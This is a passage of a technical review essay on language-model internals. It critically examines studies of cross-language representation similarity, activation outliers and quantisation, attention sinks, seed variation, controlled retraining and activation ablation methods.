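1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers record its residual stream at the last token of "France".
2. They apply the rotation for each layer, without fitting it again for this task.
3. The German model reads the same kind of sentence about another country. From a chosen layer upwards, the researchers replace its activations at the country's name with the rotated English ones.
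4. They check whether "Paris" has become more likely as the German model's next word.

Among the 870 combinations of thirty countries, the answer from the English model became more likely in 66% to 85%, depending on the second model's language. Activations taken from the second model itself, which need no rotation, worked in 76% to 98% of combinations. Random activations with similar statistics worked in about half, and unrotated activations from the English model worked in fewer.

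Zhou and colleagues write that the intervention "flips the prediction", which overstates the result, because a rise in the probability of "Paris" from 0.1% to 0.2% would count as a success. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get good results. With a fixed starting layer, the success rate for German fell from 85% to 79.7%. Still, the rotated activations did better than random ones for all seven kinds of fact tested between English and German, and the difference was clear for the four with the most data. For a country's continent, the figures were 53.3% for rotated activations and 5.3% for random ones.

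The German model can therefore make some use of information from a model that learned only English. This is further evidence, beyond a high similarity score, that the two models have similar internal structure. It doesn't show where that structure came from, because shared documents could produce interchangeable activations as easily as a shared world could. The case for a shared world depends on how separate the training data was.

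### What models in different languages still share

The Goldfish models have the same architecture, training code and settings. To see whether this affects how similar they are, Zhou and colleagues compared the English Goldfish model with a Pythia model of the same width and depth, which other researchers had trained on different English text. The two were similar near the first and last layers but less similar in the middle. Pairs of Goldfish models in different languages don't show this dip, so their common design and training procedure probably account for some of their similarity in the middle layers.

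Zhou and colleagues also compared five larger models from different groups, for English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA was 0.71, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. They inaccurately describe these models as monolingual and as "sharing nothing but the objective of modelling text". The English and Chinese models have the same architecture. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues built the Polish model, Bielik, from Alibaba's multilingual Qwen2.5 1.5B and trained it further on Polish and some English (*Bielik v3 Small*, 2025). The Italian model was trained on 100 billion Italian tokens and 100 billion English ones, according to Sapienza NLP's *Model Card for Minerva-1B-base-v1.0*.

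Without these two models, only three of the ten pairs remain. Their CKAs are 0.69, 0.70 and 0.84, so the main result still holds. The Polish model was trained on plenty of English, yet its pairs have some of the lowest scores, between 0.61 and 0.67. So exposure to English is unlikely to explain the other pairs' high scores.

The other Goldfish corpora could also contain some English text. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each of the eight non-English corpora and found at most 0.1% English. That is about 1 MB per model, less than the smallest amount of text they trained any model on.

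The check would miss translations, because a German page translated from English counts as German even though it has the same content as the original. Such pairs are more likely when corpora share sources. For example, Sapienza NLP's *Minerva Tech Page* lists two collections derived from Common Crawl as the main sources of web text for the Minerva models. But the Goldfish corpora are tiny compared with the web. If the English corpus held a random thousandth of all English pages, it would contain the originals of only about one in a thousand translated German pages. The proportion would be higher if the corpora draw heavily on sources that exist in many languages, such as Wikipedia or the Bible.

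Translations are probably too rare to explain a CKA of 0.78, although nobody has measured how common they are in these corpora. Shared topics are harder to rule out as an explanation. German and Hindi texts both cover football, elections and the weather, and often the same matches and elections. This overlap reflects what people choose to write about as well as the world they share.

### Adding a second language

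If different languages simply described the same world, adding a second language to a model's training should hardly change how it represents English. *Double Trouble* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested this with 40 models of 310 million parameters each, with the same architecture, tokenizer and training recipe. Some learned only English, and the others learned English and one of eight other languages: Bulgarian, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Indonesian, Persian or Ukrainian.

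To compare two models, they fitted a rotation on 3,000 common English words and then examined 1,000 other English concepts. For each model, they drew 50 directions between opposites, such as from red to white, and measured how far along each direction a concept such as "wedding dress" falls. For one direction, the disagreement between models A and B is

D = average over concepts of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B|,

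where *x* is the concept's activation vector after rotation and *u* is the direction, scaled to length 1. Models that differ only in their random seed also disagree, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between English-only models with different seeds.

A bilingual model spends half its training on the other language, so it could not match an English-only model in both the amount of English and the total amount of training. Each comparison therefore matched only one of the two, using either the same English documents for both models or separate ones.

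| Matched between models | English documents | Disagreement between seeds | Median extra disagreement | Extra as a share of seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | same | 2.26 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | separate | 2.26 | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | same | 3.20 | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | separate | 3.20 | 0.32 | 10% |

The extra disagreement was positive in all 32 comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the second language changes how the model organises English concepts, and that the direction of the change depends on which language it is. This counts against the simplest version of the shared-world explanation, in which text in any language leads to the same representation.

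The effect is small, though, adding 7% to 17% to the disagreement that changing the random seed alone produces. Disagreement between seeds also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.18 in the first two rows and 0.30 in the others, and these figures come from only three pairs of seeds. The 32 comparisons are not independent, because they use the same estimates of seed disagreement. If those estimates were too low, all 32 results would be too high. Each bilingual condition also had only one seed.

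Training length may explain part of the results in the first two rows. The bilingual model in those rows trained for twice as long as the English-only one, and doubling the training length also raises disagreement between English-only models from 2.26 to 3.20. In the last two rows, the bilingual model saw half as much English as the English-only one. A useful further control would replace the second language with a very different kind of English text. Ordinary physical words, such as names of body parts, moved at least as much as the cultural concepts, so the change does not seem to be limited to topics on which cultures differ.

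The table also provides a direct test of whether shared documents make models more alike. If they do, training on separate documents should increase the disagreement. Separate documents increased it by 0.02 when the amount of English was matched and reduced it by 0.21 when total training was matched. The changes also went in both directions across individual languages. Li and colleagues found a fairly consistent effect of overlap, perhaps because their image models went through the data so many times. Mukherjee and colleagues' models probably went through their English text only once or twice, which is closer to how labs pretrain large models.

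### How much common documents explain

Models seem able to arrange the meanings of sentences in broadly similar ways without training on the same documents. Models trained in different languages do this with little or no text in common, and the similarity is well above what shuffling produces. The evidence doesn't show whether the similarity comes from the world itself, the topics people choose to write about, or properties that all human languages share.

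Shared documents could still increase that similarity. Li and colleagues' experiments show that this can happen, but no experiment has measured the size of the effect in a large language model. Shared documents should matter most for details that only a few sources contain, such as an obscure fact or an odd association between two words, because independent texts are unlikely to repeat these. High scores for sentences in translation provide little information about such details.

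These results make overlapping documents a less likely explanation for Jeong's finding that emotion geometries from different labs correlate at 0.83 on average. They also weaken Jeong's suggestion that the geometry comes from the English language, because the English Goldfish model is nearly as similar to the Japanese one (CKA of 0.81 for plain averages over tokens) as to the French one (0.85). But those scores are for general sentences, and two models could represent these similarly while arranging emotions differently.

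Researchers could test this directly with few resources by translating Jeong's passages and running them through the nine Goldfish models. If the resulting geometries correlated at close to 0.83, shared English documents would explain little of the similarity. A much lower correlation would be harder to interpret, because models this small may not represent 21 emotions clearly in any language. Comparing two English Goldfish models trained on separate documents would help show whether the difference in language or the small size of the models was responsible.

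## Retraining models with one ingredient changed

In *controlled retraining*, researchers train models from scratch that differ in only one chosen ingredient. The experiments on data overlap did this with pairs of models that differed only in how much text they shared, and the same approach works for any other part of a recipe. Because the researchers decide which model gets the ingredient, a lab's budget or the year of release can't confound the comparison. Retraining sometimes corrects conclusions that people had drawn from existing models.

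### Very large activations and model size

In many language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest. These *activation outliers* make it harder to save memory by *quantising* a model, which often means rounding its weights and activations to 8-bit integers from −127 to 127. The largest activation in a list determines the step size. If the largest is 3, a step is about 0.024, and an activation of 0.2 rounds to 8 steps. If the largest is 60, a step is about 0.47, and 0.2 rounds to zero.

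In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) looked for outliers in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. They counted a dimension as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. Between 6 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of layers with outliers jumped from 65% to 100%, and the share of token positions from 35% to 75%. Simple 8-bit quantisation began to fail at about the same size. Several later papers treated outliers as emerging with scale.

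However, the model with 6 billion parameters was EleutherAI's GPT-J, and the one with 6.7 billion came from Meta. The jump therefore coincided with a change of developer, training data and software. Dettmers and colleagues also found that the number of outlier dimensions rose steadily as perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell, but did not rise steadily with size. They suggested that size was only one factor among many.

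Among much larger models, Meta's OPT-175B loses a lot of accuracy after simple 8-bit quantisation, while BigScience's BLOOM-176B loses little. Size alone can't explain this, because the two models are nearly the same size. But they also differ in data, architecture, hardware and optimiser settings, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

### Eleven versions of one model

Researchers at the AI company Cohere took up this puzzle. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, kept the architecture, tokenizer and training data fixed and varied four training settings:

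- *Weight decay*, at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.
- *Dropout*, at 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8.
- *Gradient clipping*, which limits the size of any single update to the weights, on or off.
- *Numerical precision*, in one of two 16-bit formats. The format bf16 covers a much wider range of magnitudes than fp16 but keeps fewer digits.

They began with models of 410 million parameters, but quantisation hardly affected any of them. They then trained eleven versions with 6 billion parameters, each for up to 75,000 steps. They tested every version on eight tasks before and after quantising its weights and activations to 8 bits.

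| Setting varied | Held fixed | Average change in score after quantisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 / 0.001 | no clipping, bf16 | −0.09% / −1.36% |
| Clipping on / off | weight decay 0.001, bf16 | +0.41% / −1.36% |
| bf16 / fp16 | weight decay 0.01, clipping on | +0.8% / −1.73% |
| Dropout 0 / 0.4 / 0.8 | weight decay 0.1, clipping on, bf16 | +0.32% / −0.27% / −0.57% |

Before quantisation, all versions scored similarly except the one with dropout of 0.8, which scored much worse. The different drops in score after quantisation therefore don't simply reflect better and worse models. A score can also rise slightly, because rounding changes some answers, a few of them from wrong to right.

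The smaller differences in the table may be noise. One of the eight tasks has only 100 questions, and changing one answer there moves the average by almost 0.2%, about twice the 0.09% loss. Nearly half of the 1.36% loss comes from a different task, in which the model supplies the last word of a passage. Ahmadian and colleagues also trained each version only once, so it is unknown how much the losses would vary between random seeds.

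Their internal measurements support the result for precision. At their example layer, rounding the activations introduced 6.9 times as much error in the fp16 version as in the bf16 version. This is consistent with the two large models, since BigScience trained BLOOM in bf16 and Meta trained OPT in fp16.

The researchers then combined the best settings (weight decay of 0.1, clipping, no dropout and bf16) and trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to completion. Quantisation barely changed the largest model's performance. The paper's text reports a loss of about a quarter of a percent, while its detailed results show the average score rising from 77.31 to 77.39. The OPT model closest in size, with 66 billion parameters, loses about 42% when quantised.

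A model with 52 billion parameters can therefore avoid the problem, so scale alone is not enough to cause it. The experiment doesn't show that precision or weight decay explains why OPT fails. The worst 6-billion-parameter version lost 1.73%, far less than 42%, and nobody trained a 52-billion-parameter model with the worse settings. Training one takes about 20 days on 2,048 Google TPU cores. A 6-billion-parameter version took about 72 hours on 128 cores, less than a hundredth as much computing. Architecture could also matter, but Ahmadian and colleagues did not vary it.

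It is also unclear how much the experiment shows about outliers themselves. None of the 6-billion-parameter versions had any outlier dimensions by Dettmers and colleagues' definition. When Ahmadian and colleagues lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, only the fp16 version with weight decay of 0.01 had any. With a threshold that adapts to each token, there were two outlier dimensions at the highest weight decay, none at the middle value and two at the lowest. The settings clearly changed the activations in some way that the number of outlier dimensions did not capture.

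### Longer training and three image models

A more recent claim about outliers relies on existing models. In *S2D*, Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026) studied CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2, three models that learn to match images with text. Both the largest activations and the amount of training increase from each model to the next. Chavan and colleagues conclude that prolonged training with AdamW, a widely used optimiser, produces outliers. They call the comparison "controlled observations" because all three image networks have the same basic architecture, ViT-Base.

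The models differ in many other ways:

| | CLIP | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Google | Google |
| Training data | OpenAI's own collection of images and captions | Google's WebLI collection, English captions | WebLI, captions in many languages |
| Task | pick the right caption for each image from a batch | judge separately whether each image and caption match | the same, plus captioning and predicting hidden parts of images |
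| Text tokenizer | OpenAI's | a different one | a third, with a much larger vocabulary |
| Summary of the image | taken from one special token | pooled from all parts of the image | pooled from all parts of the image |

Any of these could affect the largest activations, and with only three models no adjustment can separate them.

A fairer test would follow a single model through training. Ahmadian and colleagues did this with some of their language models and found that the loss from quantisation grew with the number of training steps, so the claim about longer training may be right. But the learning rate also changes during a run, so the best test would train the same recipe for two different lengths, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule.

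Chavan and colleagues have much better evidence for another claim, that outliers come from weight matrices that stretch their inputs very strongly in a few directions. They trained SigLIP 2 further with and without a penalty on the strongest stretching. In one layer, the penalty reduced the largest activation from 1,166 to 615. Accuracy at full precision stayed at 85.0%, while accuracy after one method of 4-bit quantisation rose from 65.6% to 73.0%. Both versions started from the same network and otherwise had the same training, so the penalty very likely caused the differences.

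### Why models attend to the first token

Retraining can also explain a feature that nearly every model has. In each layer of a transformer, *attention heads* move information between tokens. At each token, a head gives a score to that token and every earlier one, then converts the scores into weights with a formula called *softmax*:

weight on token j = exp(s_j) / Σ exp(s_k),

where s_j is the score of token j and the sum runs over all the tokens the head can see. The head then takes a weighted average of information from those tokens. The weights are always positive and add up to 1, so even a head with nothing useful to fetch has to put its weight somewhere.

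Much of that weight goes to the first token, even when the token is meaningless. Researchers call this an *attention sink*. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), Gu, Pang and colleagues found sinks in every model family they examined: GPT-2, Pythia, OPT, Llama and Mistral. In the largest GPT-2, 77% of attention heads gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. The share was 92% in Llama 2 7B, 97% in Mistral 7B and 99% in Llama 3 8B. Sinks appeared even in a Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and they remained when the input was random tokens.

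Anyone who only compared these models might conclude that a good language model has to develop attention sinks. Gu and colleagues instead trained small Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, each time changing something in the recipe. Here are some of the results, where a lower loss means better predictions:

| Version | Heads with a sink on the first token | Loss on new text |
|---|---|---|
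| Standard recipe, with softmax | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| No encoding of token positions | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Weight decay of 0.5 instead of 0.1 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| An extra learned slot that heads can attend to | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax, weights add up to 1 | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax, weights free | 0.4% | 3.70 |

The two sigmoid versions are the most informative pair. Sigmoid is a different formula for turning scores into positive weights. Replacing softmax with sigmoid did not remove the sinks as long as the weights still had to add up to 1. Dropping that requirement almost eliminated the sinks, and the model predicted text slightly better. This suggests that the requirement causes the sinks. The extra slot supports the same explanation. It contributes nothing to the weighted average, but spare attention goes to it and the first token stops being a sink.

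The result also held in models with 1 billion parameters, where the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.1% with softmax to 2.5% with free sigmoid weights. The loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

Softmax is only part of the cause. A softmax model has no sinks early in training, and a model trained on too little text never develops them. Weight decay matters too. In Gu and colleagues' models, raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 more than doubled the share of heads with sinks, which usually come with very large activations at the first token. Ahmadian and colleagues, however, found that higher weight decay made models easier to quantise. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different model sizes and ranges of weight decay and measured different outcomes, but they show the risk of generalising from one kind of extreme value to another.

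*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for why the sum matters. It uses a simple task. When a special trigger token appears, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start token. At every other position it must output zero.

1. At an ordinary position, the attention weights add up to 1, so the head has to attend to something.
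2. To output zero, it has to attend to tokens that contribute nothing.
3. Ordinary tokens can't contribute nothing, because the model needs their content when the trigger appears.
4. The start token has no content, so nearly all the attention must go there.

Ran-Milo proves that a one-layer softmax model needs a sink at every ordinary position to do this task almost perfectly. A model with several layers needs a sink in at least one layer and position. With *ReLU attention*, which allows all the weights to be zero, a model can do the task without a sink. The proof covers an artificial task and simplified networks, but some heads in real models behave similarly. For example, one head in Google's Gemma 7B responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start token.

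Softmax explains why a model needs a sink, but not why the sink is at the first token. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trace the location to another design choice these models share, which is that a token can't attend to later tokens. The first token can therefore attend only to itself. Every other token mixes information from several positions, so its attention output is weaker and more variable. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first two layers amplify this difference into a large activation at the first token that points in nearly the same direction whatever the text is, and heads in later layers attend to it.

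Many models also put a special start token before every text. When Peng and colleagues removed it, the share of heads with a sink fell only from 93.7% to 89.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, but from 87.5% to 1.9% in Mistral 7B. They attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which prevents later tokens from attending to the start of a long text. This explanation again rests on a comparison between two labs' models. Gu and colleagues had trained small models with a sliding window and tested them without a start token. The first token was still a sink if the window was large enough, so the window alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

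The five families that Gu and colleagues examined had all inherited softmax attention from the original transformer design, so a feature found in every lab's models can come from a design choice that every lab made. Comparing those families could not have revealed softmax's role, because none of them lacked it. Ran-Milo notes that sinks don't appear in newer models that use *gated attention*, which can switch off a head's output, or in those based on Mamba, the recurrent design. This is weak evidence on its own, since these models differ from the others in several ways, but it is consistent with the retraining experiments.

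### How much models vary between seeds

A difference between two retrained models could also be due to chance. The random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. To tell the effect of the changed ingredient from this variation, researchers have to know how large the variation is.

A few public suites of models let researchers measure the effect of changing one ingredient. EleutherAI's Pythia provides models of many sizes trained on the same data in the same order, with checkpoints saved throughout training. PolyPythia adds random seeds for five of the sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. DataDecide, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), covers 25 data recipes, with three seeds each at 1 billion parameters.

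*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) tracks how much the models' predictions differ during training across five of the PolyPythia seeds. The models first become more alike while learning how common each word is. They then diverge sharply as they begin to use context, though all keep improving. After about 2,000 steps, the larger models slowly become more alike again, but the smallest don't and end up about as different from one another as they were before training.

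Fehlauer and colleagues also found that models trained with different seeds agree much more on common words and on grammatical words such as "the" than on rare words and nouns. No single figure therefore describes how much seeds matter, so someone who studies an internal statistic has to measure how much that statistic varies across seeds at the model size they are studying.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured seed variation on a larger scale. They took the 75 DataDecide models with 1 billion parameters, gave each the same safety training with two different seeds, and computed a safety score for each of the 150 resulting models. The data recipe accounted for 49% of the variance in the scores, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%. These shares are uncertain because there were only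 25 recipes, and the interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%.

Training one model on each of two data recipes can rank the recipes in the wrong order. Chang and colleagues compared single-model results with the averages of all six models per recipe, and the single models reversed the ranking in 23.4% of comparisons. A single model's score estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.44 percentage points, which is about as large as the standard deviation of the 25 recipes' averages (3.5 points).

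More runs reduce the noise in a predictable way. If single runs vary with standard deviation σ, and each recipe has *n* runs, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of

σ √(2/n).

If the standard deviation between runs of the same recipe is 3.44 points, the standard error of the difference between two recipes' averages is 4.9 points with one run per recipe and 2.8 points with three. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points at the usual 0.05 significance threshold, researchers would need about nine runs of each recipe. They would need about four to detect a difference of 10 points.

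The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. Gu and colleagues report one figure for each version of their small model, but the share of heads with a sink fell from 18.2% to 0.4%, and different seeds are unlikely to produce a gap that large. Ahmadian and colleagues' differences of about 1 percentage point would be more convincing with repeated runs.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation. Chang and colleagues trained one of the DataDecide models twice more from the same starting weights, with the same data in the same order. The new models resembled the original only slightly more than a model from a different seed did. Keeping only the starting weights or only the data order the same didn't detectably increase the resemblance. Graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding, and tiny differences early in training can grow into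 large ones. Reusing seeds across two recipes is therefore unlikely to cancel out much of the noise.

### Changing two ingredients together

The effect of one ingredient can depend on another. Ahmadian and colleagues' results contain a good example, because four of their models form a *two-by-two design*, in which two ingredients each take two values and every combination occurs. These are the changes in score after quantisation:

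| | No gradient clipping | Gradient clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Weight decay 0.1 | −0.09% | +0.32% |
| Weight decay 0.001 | −1.36% | +0.41% |

Lowering the weight decay reduces performance by 1.27 percentage points in models trained without clipping, but doesn't reduce it in models trained with clipping. If the researchers had tested weight decay only in models with clipping, they would have concluded that it doesn't matter. They think clipping partly counteracts the effect of low weight decay.

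Statisticians call this an *interaction*. Let D be 1 for low weight decay and 0 for high, and let C be 1 with clipping and 0 without. The outcome is then

y = β₀ + β₁D + β₂C + β₃DC + e,

where *e* is the variation between runs. Here β₀ is −0.09, β₁ is −1.27 (the effect of low weight decay without clipping) and β₂ is 0.41 (the effect of clipping at high weight decay). The interaction term β₃ is how much clipping changes the effect of weight decay:

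β₃ = (0.41 − 0.32) − (−1.36 + 0.09) = 1.36.

With only one run per cell, there is no way to tell how much of this is noise. Suppose someone repeated the experiment with three seeds in each cell, for a total of twelve runs. The interaction combines four cell averages, so its standard error would be

σ √(4/3) ≈ 1.15σ.

The effect of weight decay averaged over both clipping settings would have half the standard error of the interaction, because it compares all twelve runs as two groups of six. Interactions therefore take more runs to establish than average effects of the same size. With twelve runs, an interaction must be about 2.7 times σ to reach the 0.05 threshold, so an interaction of 1.36 would reach it if σ is below about 0.5 points. If each run took as much computing as Ahmadian and colleagues report, all twelve would take about a ninth of the computing needed to train one 52-billion-parameter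 model.

The same design works for internal statistics. To study attention sinks, one could train models with every combination of attention formula (softmax or unnormalized sigmoid) and weight decay (0.1 or 0.5). If weight decay promotes sinks only by strengthening a tendency that softmax creates, it should have almost no effect on sinks in the sigmoid models, and the interaction should be large.

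Larger grids can cover more ingredients. In *TokEval*, Meister (2026) trained language models that differed only in their tokenizers, which varied in the text used to build them, the rules for splitting text beforehand and the algorithm. Meister used a mixed-effects regression to relate properties of the tokenizers to the models' performance. Meister also describes fourteen models by Altıntaş and colleagues that differ only in their tokenizer. Models like these could help show how much of the resemblance within a family is due to a shared tokenizer, which Vera Zúñiga's comparison left open.

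Changing one ingredient can also change others. For example, a tokenizer that splits text into fewer tokens fits more text into the same number of tokens. Researchers who change the tokenizer can keep either the amount of text or the number of tokens the same, but not both. Reporting results both ways, as Mukherjee and colleagues did for their bilingual models, would show whether the conclusion depends on that choice.

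### When small models are misleading

Most controlled retraining uses models far smaller than the ones people want to understand. König and colleagues call such stand-ins *proxy models*. Researchers can train many of them and choose every setting, so they can reliably measure a causal effect in a small model. It is harder to determine whether the effect is the same in a large one.

Researchers can sometimes predict a large model's performance very accurately from small models. DeepSeek, for example, did this for a model with 67 billion parameters, using models that needed a thousandth of the computing power. Predictions are most accurate for the pretraining loss, which falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Predictions of other outcomes have a mixed record, and König and colleagues know of several studies in which such predictions failed once the training data or other parts of the recipe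 changed.

Results from small models can fail to carry over to large ones because the outcome being studied hardly exists in small models. If Ahmadian and colleagues had stopped at 410 million parameters, they would have concluded that weight decay and precision do not affect the loss from quantisation. A null result at 1 billion parameters is similarly weak evidence about a feature that appears only in much larger models.

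Effects can also change with model size because developers change several settings as models grow, and some effects depend on those settings. Larger models usually need a lower learning rate, for example, and Gu and colleagues found that a lower learning rate makes attention sinks weaker. The effect of weight decay on sinks could therefore be different at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion because of the learning rate alone.

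Researchers also save computing power by stopping training early, as Ahmadian and colleagues did with their eleven versions, or by fine-tuning a finished model instead of retraining it. But the effects of fine-tuning can differ from those of pretraining. König and colleagues give the example of studies that fine-tune models on private data for several passes to test whether they leak it. These studies overestimate the leak because a document typically appears only once in pretraining, and the model may later forget it. Likewise, fine-tuning a finished model on a kind of text could produce a different internal feature than the same text would have produced during pretraining.

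The best safeguard is to measure the effect at several sizes, predict it for a larger one, and then train both versions of the model at that larger size. König and colleagues point out that small models alone can't establish that a result carries over. Gu and colleagues trained both versions at 1 billion parameters, one with softmax and one with sigmoid. Ahmadian and colleagues trained only the version with good settings at 52 billion, so they couldn't measure what the settings contribute at that size.

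Open recipes make such checks much easier. Ai2 publishes the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models. Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, also publishes its experiments as they run, including those that fail. With a complete recipe, outsiders don't have to guess the original settings when they change one ingredient of a model that people actually use. Chang and colleagues could separate the influence of starting weights, data order and hardware only because Ai2 had released everything needed to repeat a DataDecide run exactly.

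Researchers can also start from an intermediate OLMo checkpoint and change the rest of the recipe, which takes less compute than a full run. This measures the effect of a late change, which may differ from the effect of the same change made at the start. Full runs still take a lot of compute, even with an open recipe. According to Chang and colleagues, another team needed about 15,000 hours on Nvidia A100 chips for each of ten 7-billion-parameter runs that differed only in the seed.

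An effect measured in OLMo may not occur in Llama or Claude, whose developers keep much of their recipes secret. Researchers could test the same change in Marin, which uses a different recipe. If the effect is similar there, it is more likely to hold in other models. If it differs, they can swap ingredients between the two recipes until they find the one that causes the difference.

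## Intervening on activations inside trained models

Retraining a model can show why it has a feature, but only if researchers know how the model was trained and can afford to repeat the training. Anyone with a model's weights can instead change its activations while it runs, which shows what a feature does but not why training produced it.

"Ablation" refers to both kinds of experiment. In a *training ablation*, researchers remove or replace part of the training recipe and train again, as Gu and colleagues did when they replaced softmax to find out why attention sinks form. In a *component ablation*, they remove a direction, neuron or attention head from a trained model. Removing a Llama attention head that has a sink would show which predictions depend on that head, but not why it developed the sink.

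### Removing, swapping and adding

To remove a direction, researchers first scale it to length 1. Call the result u, and let h be the residual stream at some layer and token. The product u · h measures how far h extends along u, and subtracting that part gives

h′ = h − (u · h)u = (I − uuᵀ)h.

The remaining layers then run on h′ instead of h. In a toy model with two units, let u be (0.6, 0.8) and h be (5, 0). Then u · h is 3, and h′ is (5, 0) − 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4), which is at right angles to u. To remove several directions at once, researchers replace h with h − UUᵀh, where the columns of the matrix U are those directions, set at right angles to one another.

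If activations usually measure about 10 along u, a value of 0 is as unusual as a value of 20. Setting the value to 0 may therefore change the output only because later layers were never trained on such activations. Replacing the value with its average avoids this problem.

In *activation patching*, researchers replace an activation with one saved from another run, then run the remaining layers and see how the output changes. Zhou and colleagues did this between models trained in different languages. When both runs use the same model, the saved activation needs no rotation.

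*Steering* adds a vector v to the activations, usually at every token:

h′ = h + αv.

The steering vector is often the difference between average activations on two kinds of text. Adding it has no effect if the strength α is too low and makes the model write nonsense if α is too high. A successful steering experiment shows that later layers can respond to a direction, but the model may never use it that way on its own. It is better evidence of ordinary use if removing the direction changes the model's behavior more than removing other directions does.

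Choosing those other directions takes some care. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) points out that later layers may barely respond to a random vector, so almost any real direction would look important by comparison. To avoid this, the paper uses differences between the model's own activations at two random tokens as its control directions.

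### Shared information that may go unused

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, published in May 2026, Usama and Chang tested whether information that models share contributes to their answers. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 instruct models from 8 families. Most of the analysis covers the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

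Models were more alike on problems most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems most of them solved (0.830), though the reverse was true for mathematics. Usama and Chang also split each model at the layer where a probe first predicts better than chance whether the model will answer correctly. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models process questions similarly but produce answers differently. However, they also report a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.274.

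In the main test, a linear probe was trained on one model's activations to predict whether that model would answer correctly, then applied to another model. The paper doesn't explain how a probe can transfer between models of different widths. The transferred probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% for a probe trained on shuffled labels. Always guessing the more common outcome would be right 62.9% of the time, so the transferred probe improved on that by only about 3 percentage points.

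Removing the directions that the probe relied on, at the layer where it worked best, changed only 1.5% of answers. This test used the five problems that all 14 models solved, which allow at most 70 answers, so 1.5% is about one answer. A larger test used problems that at least ten models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems per model. Across eight models, 3% to 7% of answers changed, with a mean of 5.5%.

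Usama and Chang call the shared information "epiphenomenal", meaning that models encode it without using it. Small effects would be expected if this were true, but they could also have several other causes.

Removing a probe's direction can have little effect because the probe found the wrong direction. Suppose the model uses direction u, and the probe finds direction w, which has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with u. Removing w lowers the value along u by only 0.5², or 25%, so later layers can still use most of the signal. A probe that barely beats chance could easily be this far off.

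The model may also hold the same information in more than one place. If a later layer gives the right answer whenever either of two directions is active, removing only one doesn't change the answer, even though the model uses both. Later layers could also recompute information that researchers removed at a single layer.

The probe could also predict success using a direction that reflects how difficult a question looks but contains nothing about the answer. Removing that direction would leave the answer intact, even if the models share and use much other information.

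Usama and Chang also zeroed single attention heads in six models. Zeroing the most influential head changed between 20% and 63% of 30 correct answers, depending on the model, so these models' answers are not generally hard to disturb. But as they acknowledge, zeroing a whole head also disrupts much else. They report no control in which they removed other directions, so it is unclear whether 5.5% is more than removing an arbitrary direction would cause.

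The experiment therefore shows that these answers rarely depend on this particular set of directions at this layer. To show that models don't use the information, researchers would have to keep removing directions until no new probe could find it at this layer or any later one. They would also need to measure how each answer's probability changes, because the probability of the chosen answer can fall a lot without changing which answer the model gives.

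### Moving activations between architectures

Patching activations between models tests more directly whether they use similar internal states. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first posted in August 2026, Cárdenas Piepereit trained small networks to translate activations from one model's middle layer into another's. The models were Alibaba's Qwen2 0.5B, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, Mistral 7B and Google's FLAN-T5.

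The first test used 20 new questions. For each, Cárdenas Piepereit checked whether the translated activation was closest to the second model's own activation for the same question. For the three pairs without FLAN-T5, this happened in 45% to 50% of cases, compared with 5% by chance. Translation from Qwen2 to FLAN-T5 did no better than chance.

In the second test, the receiving model got only the prompt "Answer:". Cárdenas Piepereit replaced the middle layer's output at the last token of the prompt with the translated activation, let the remaining layers run, and repeated this for each new token. The model then read its own 25-token reply. A trial succeeded if the activations for that reply were closer to those for the original question than to those for any of the other 19 questions. In the control, the injected activation came from a different question.

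| Source and target | Success with the right activation | Success with a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Phi-3-mini | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini to Mistral 7B | 0.0% | 3.3% |

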